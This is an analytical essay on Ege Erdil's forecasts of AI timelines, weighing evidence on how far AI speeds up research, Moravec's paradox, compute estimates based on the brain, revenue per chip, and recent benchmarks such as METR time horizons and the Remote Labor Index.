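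The November report also includes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, agents multiply research labour by about 1.7. With compute fixed, the formula above then gives a research speedup of only about 1.3 times, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. To speed up research 1.7 times, AI would have to multiply labour by between 2.6 and 5.7. The gap may be due to differences between the companies, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

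In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares time horizons at 80% reliability. For the best models on 1 September, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. He also finds that the gap is growing.

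Much of that gap depends on the 80% threshold. If agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their horizon at 50% reliability is probably around two hours, or about ten times the 12 minutes. Real assignments can also be vague or impossible, and a modest share of such assignments would keep success below 80% even on short tasks. Naam's comparison still supports Erdil's first point, that clean tests leave out a lot of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data and may be ahead. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures reported by The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

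### The odds after METR's report

Even if METR is right, a doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress to which Erdil gave a 10% chance. METR measured benchmark scores, which rise with larger training runs as well as with better algorithms, over a year when AI companies were adding chips quickly. The formula also allows a 1.7-fold speed-up with an elasticity of only 0.5, which limits the speed-up to twofold. An elasticity that low would be much harder to defend if AI tripled the pace of progress without more chips.

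However, the result weakens Erdil's first reason. He expected automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. If AI is already responsible for most of a doubling at Anthropic, research there is probably much more automated than the average office job, though still far from fully automated.

When he debated Kokotajlo in late November, Erdil still thought the evidence was too weak to make a software-only singularity likely. In Patel's transcript, he describes it as producing something like ten years of progress in six months, which is a twentyfold speed-up. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance within three years, whereas his essay gave a tenfold speed-up a 10% chance within ten years. If the chance is spread evenly over each period, his estimate rose from about 1% a year to between 3 and 7%, even though the speed-up is twice as large.

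Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects today's weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. Erdil thinks data is one of the things that would hold the loop back. Patel nevertheless writes that the two men agree their probabilities don't differ hugely.

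## Moravec's paradox and the computing power that work requires

Erdil's third argument is that ordinary office work will demand more of AI than its results in mathematics and programming suggest. He starts from an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that computers could already play checkers as well as an adult but could not see or move around as well as a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had little time to make people good at abstract thought, so human performance there is easier for machines to match.

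Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, asks what evolution could have improved. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while storing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. Genes are therefore too small to contain what a brain knows, though they can contain a design for a brain that learns well from little data. Evolution could have refined a skill this way only if the skill is old and helped its owners survive and reproduce. Basic communication is old, but Erdil argues that communicating well brings little advantage when nobody else can do it.

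Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has refined a skill, so Erdil looks at how much people differ in it. He told Barnett that chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software quality combined to get from club player to world champion. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. By the same reasoning, abilities that almost everyone has, such as assembling IKEA furniture (Barnett's example), should be the hardest to automate.

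### From moving around to office work

Remote work needs little of the movement that the paradox was originally about. To apply the paradox to such work, Erdil has to argue that the work depends on another ability evolution has refined. His main candidate is agency, the ability to make a plan, carry it out and adapt it when circumstances change.

Patel objected that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it must have evolved recently, and AI should pick it up quickly. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals. He thought humans had pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from, and that AI with the abilities animals have might already amount to AGI. The argument depends heavily on this point, and they did not settle it. A lion stalking a gazelle shows persistence, but running a project for six months may take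 a different skill.

Erdil had better evidence that AI was bad at agency in 2025, whatever the reason. Claude could explain how to get out of a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, but it was stuck there for days when it played. He also described a puzzle in which one file in a numbered series contains a password. If a file is empty, so are all the files before it. The password must be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random, even though each attempt cost them money.

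The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out makes it look as if whatever is easy for one is hard for the other. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that machines can learn without the older skills it builds on. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

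Erdil's version of the paradox is more modest than the slogan, and he calls it speculative. He thinks the same tasks would tend to be hard for people and machines if evolution had not favoured some skills over others. He therefore included software engineering and the abstract reasoning parts of AI research in his 2024 list of work that AI should automate early. That makes it harder to argue, as he did four months later, that AI research will be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, unless the messier parts of the job dominate.

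Erdil's argument about the breadth of jobs does not depend on evolution. Jobs combine many skills, and Besiroglu estimated that the world could afford enough extra compute for only about one more major capability. Erdil told Barnett that the list of missing skills also tends to grow, because progress on one exposes another. For instance, models had become good at common-sense questions about what happens when someone stacks or moves objects, but this had not transformed the economy. Barnett answered that most of the value might appear only once AI had all the necessary skills, so its past impact would be a poor guide to its future impact. Erdil agreed, although his own forecast relies on revenue trends.

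### How much compute would be enough?

Erdil expects AI's advantage over people to shrink as it takes on skills that people are better adapted to. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the kind of tasks done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He concludes that when AI first becomes able to do all remote work, it will need at least as much compute as the brains of the people who do that work now.

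One problem with this comparison is that Deep Research was less than three months old, while computers had been doing arithmetic for decades. New AI abilities often start out expensive and get cheaper quickly. Besiroglu told Patel that GPT-4o was perhaps a hundred times cheaper to run than the original GPT-4, released two years earlier.

Erdil estimates the brain's computing power by treating each firing of a connection as roughly one arithmetic step. With 100 trillion connections, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s. He uses the middle value, 10^15, which is about what one H100 performs. Eight billion brains together then perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

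He expects a dollar to buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years if chips keep improving at the present rate. Spending $10 trillion a year, which he calls generous, would then buy:

10^13 dollars × 3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar ÷ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP/s

That is about 12 times the total for all human brains. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, equivalent to four million brains.

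The stock has grown quickly since then. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's July estimate that the largest sites have about 12 million, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, though this is rough because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

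*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a slower recent trend, with the amount added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year from July 2026, it will match the combined computing power of all human brains in early 2032.

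Erdil's reasoning is about remote workers, not everyone alive. The next table assumes that a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers could do their jobs from home, and that each works 2,000 hours a year. It shows when AI would match them and what the compute would cost. The costs start from a 2025 rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 and assume that a dollar buys about 29% more compute each year, the rate that Erdil's figure for 2045 implies given that starting price.

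| Brains to match | H100 equivalents | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | Early 2032 | $23 trillion |
| People who could work from home | 700 million | Mid-2029 | $4 trillion |
| The same people, counting only working hours | 160 million | Late 2027 | $1.4 trillion |

If a brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, each date moves back by two and a half years.

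The first date is hard to believe because it would require spending $23 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Compute would match all human brains around 2035 if spending leveled off at Erdil's $10 trillion, and around 2045 if it leveled off at $1 trillion, but Nvidia's revenue alone is already nearly half the lower figure. So his estimate fits a 20-year forecast only if AI needs about ten times as much compute as all human brains, or if spending soon levels off. He allows for the first possibility because he doesn't know whether AI will use compute more or less efficiently than brains do. Matching only the people who do remote work would take much less compute.

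Counting FLOP also understates recent progress. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Erdil may therefore be right that compute will be scarce, even if his estimate does not give a date.

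AI needs more than compute to do the work. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) points out that one chip already matches a brain's computing power, and that around two years earlier the largest training runs had passed the compute a brain uses in a lifetime of learning, about 10^24 FLOP. He concludes that AI lacks an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most about 10^45 FLOP to find one, and people had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30, a total he expected to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what people had used and evolution's maximum, the chance of finding a good enough algorithm by 2030 is around 20%. He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then added that the true chance should be well above that because extra compute can make up for a worse algorithm.

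### What a chip earns

Erdil also argued that AI was not yet much more productive than people. In April 2025 he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year and its stock of chips in the low millions of H100 equivalents, counting each as about one brain's worth of compute. That gives about $10,000 a year per brain's worth, close to the average output of a person worldwide. He wrote that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved dramatically. He would not be surprised if it fell by 2030.

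A participant in the online discussion replied that this is weak evidence of AI's abilities. Anyone could rent an H100 for about $2 an hour, while a US worker costs between $7 and $100 an hour. If companies can buy more chips at that price, they will keep adding them until the last one earns little more than it costs. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use costs about $17,500 a year, so revenue of around $10,000 mostly reflects the price of chips.

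Revenue per H100 equivalent now seems to be lower. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate, divided by the July 2026 stock, comes to about $3,000. This leaves out AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top AI companies. The starting point was also uncertain. The same participant put AI companies' 2025 revenue at about $20 billion, or $5,000 per H100 equivalent if there were four million of them. Erdil was probably right that revenue per chip would not rise, but it can fall even while AI becomes more useful if chips keep getting cheaper.

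The cost of a finished task is a better comparison with human pay. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help. Each attack cost about $1,000, the price of ten hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. They note that such attacks previously required significant time and expertise, or access to the most advanced models. AI probably did this more cheaply than a specialist would, but not thousands of times more cheaply, as it does translation. That fits Erdil's expectation, although software is among the things AI does best, and office work could cost more.

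### Test results since the essay

AI has become much better at long tasks since April 2025. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

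Erdil had already told Patel why he did not think such tests showed that AI could do a job. METR's tasks were self-contained and had clear measures of success, such as reducing a model's error on a given set of data. People who do well on such tasks usually have the other skills a researcher needs, so they would probably be good researchers, but an AI that does well may lack those skills.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what he cares about. It gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

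In March 2025, Erdil wrote that no good benchmark for remote work existed and that AI would do very badly on one. He warned that a straight line through the early scores might wrongly put success decades away, because benchmark scores do not rise in straight lines. He was right about that, and it makes his own 20-year median harder to defend. An S-shaped curve through the two scores would reach 90% in late summer 2027. But two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the best OpenAI model scores only about 21% in Anthropic's table. The index also leaves out work that requires a team or regular contact with the client, where Erdil would expect AI to struggle most.

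The results also count against Besiroglu's rule of one major capability per three orders of magnitude of compute. Agents went from failing almost all the freelance projects to completing two-fifths of them between late 2024 and July 2026, while the world's stock of AI compute grew only about tenfold, though training runs may have grown by a different factor. This is what one would expect if Kokotajlo is right that AI mainly needed training on long tasks rather than another new foundation.

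Vision still fits the paradox. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and small variations. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The questions were selected from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often AI makes such mistakes in ordinary use. But even occasional mistakes about what is on a screen could ruin a long task.

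### Unfamiliar games and laundry

In 2025, Besiroglu said he would change his mind if AI could download any game from Steam, the online game store, and play it to the end. That included games released after the AI's training, so that it could not have read a guide. Erdil told Barnett the same year that competent play of unfamiliar games would sway him more than even revenue growth.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, using software that an engineer had built to help it read and navigate the game. This falls well short of the test because the internet is full of guides to that game.

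In October 2024, before Erdil wrote his essay, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry, but slowly. In Patel's summary of the November 2026 debate, Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This suggests he did not think AI could do either yet.

The prediction about games is hard to reconcile with what Erdil told Barnett. If he now expects AI to pass the test within about a year, he should already have made most of the change to his forecast that he would make when it passes. His median did move from about 2045 to 2040, perhaps partly for this reason. Or he may have come to think, as he did about booking flights, that playing games is only a small part of what a job requires.
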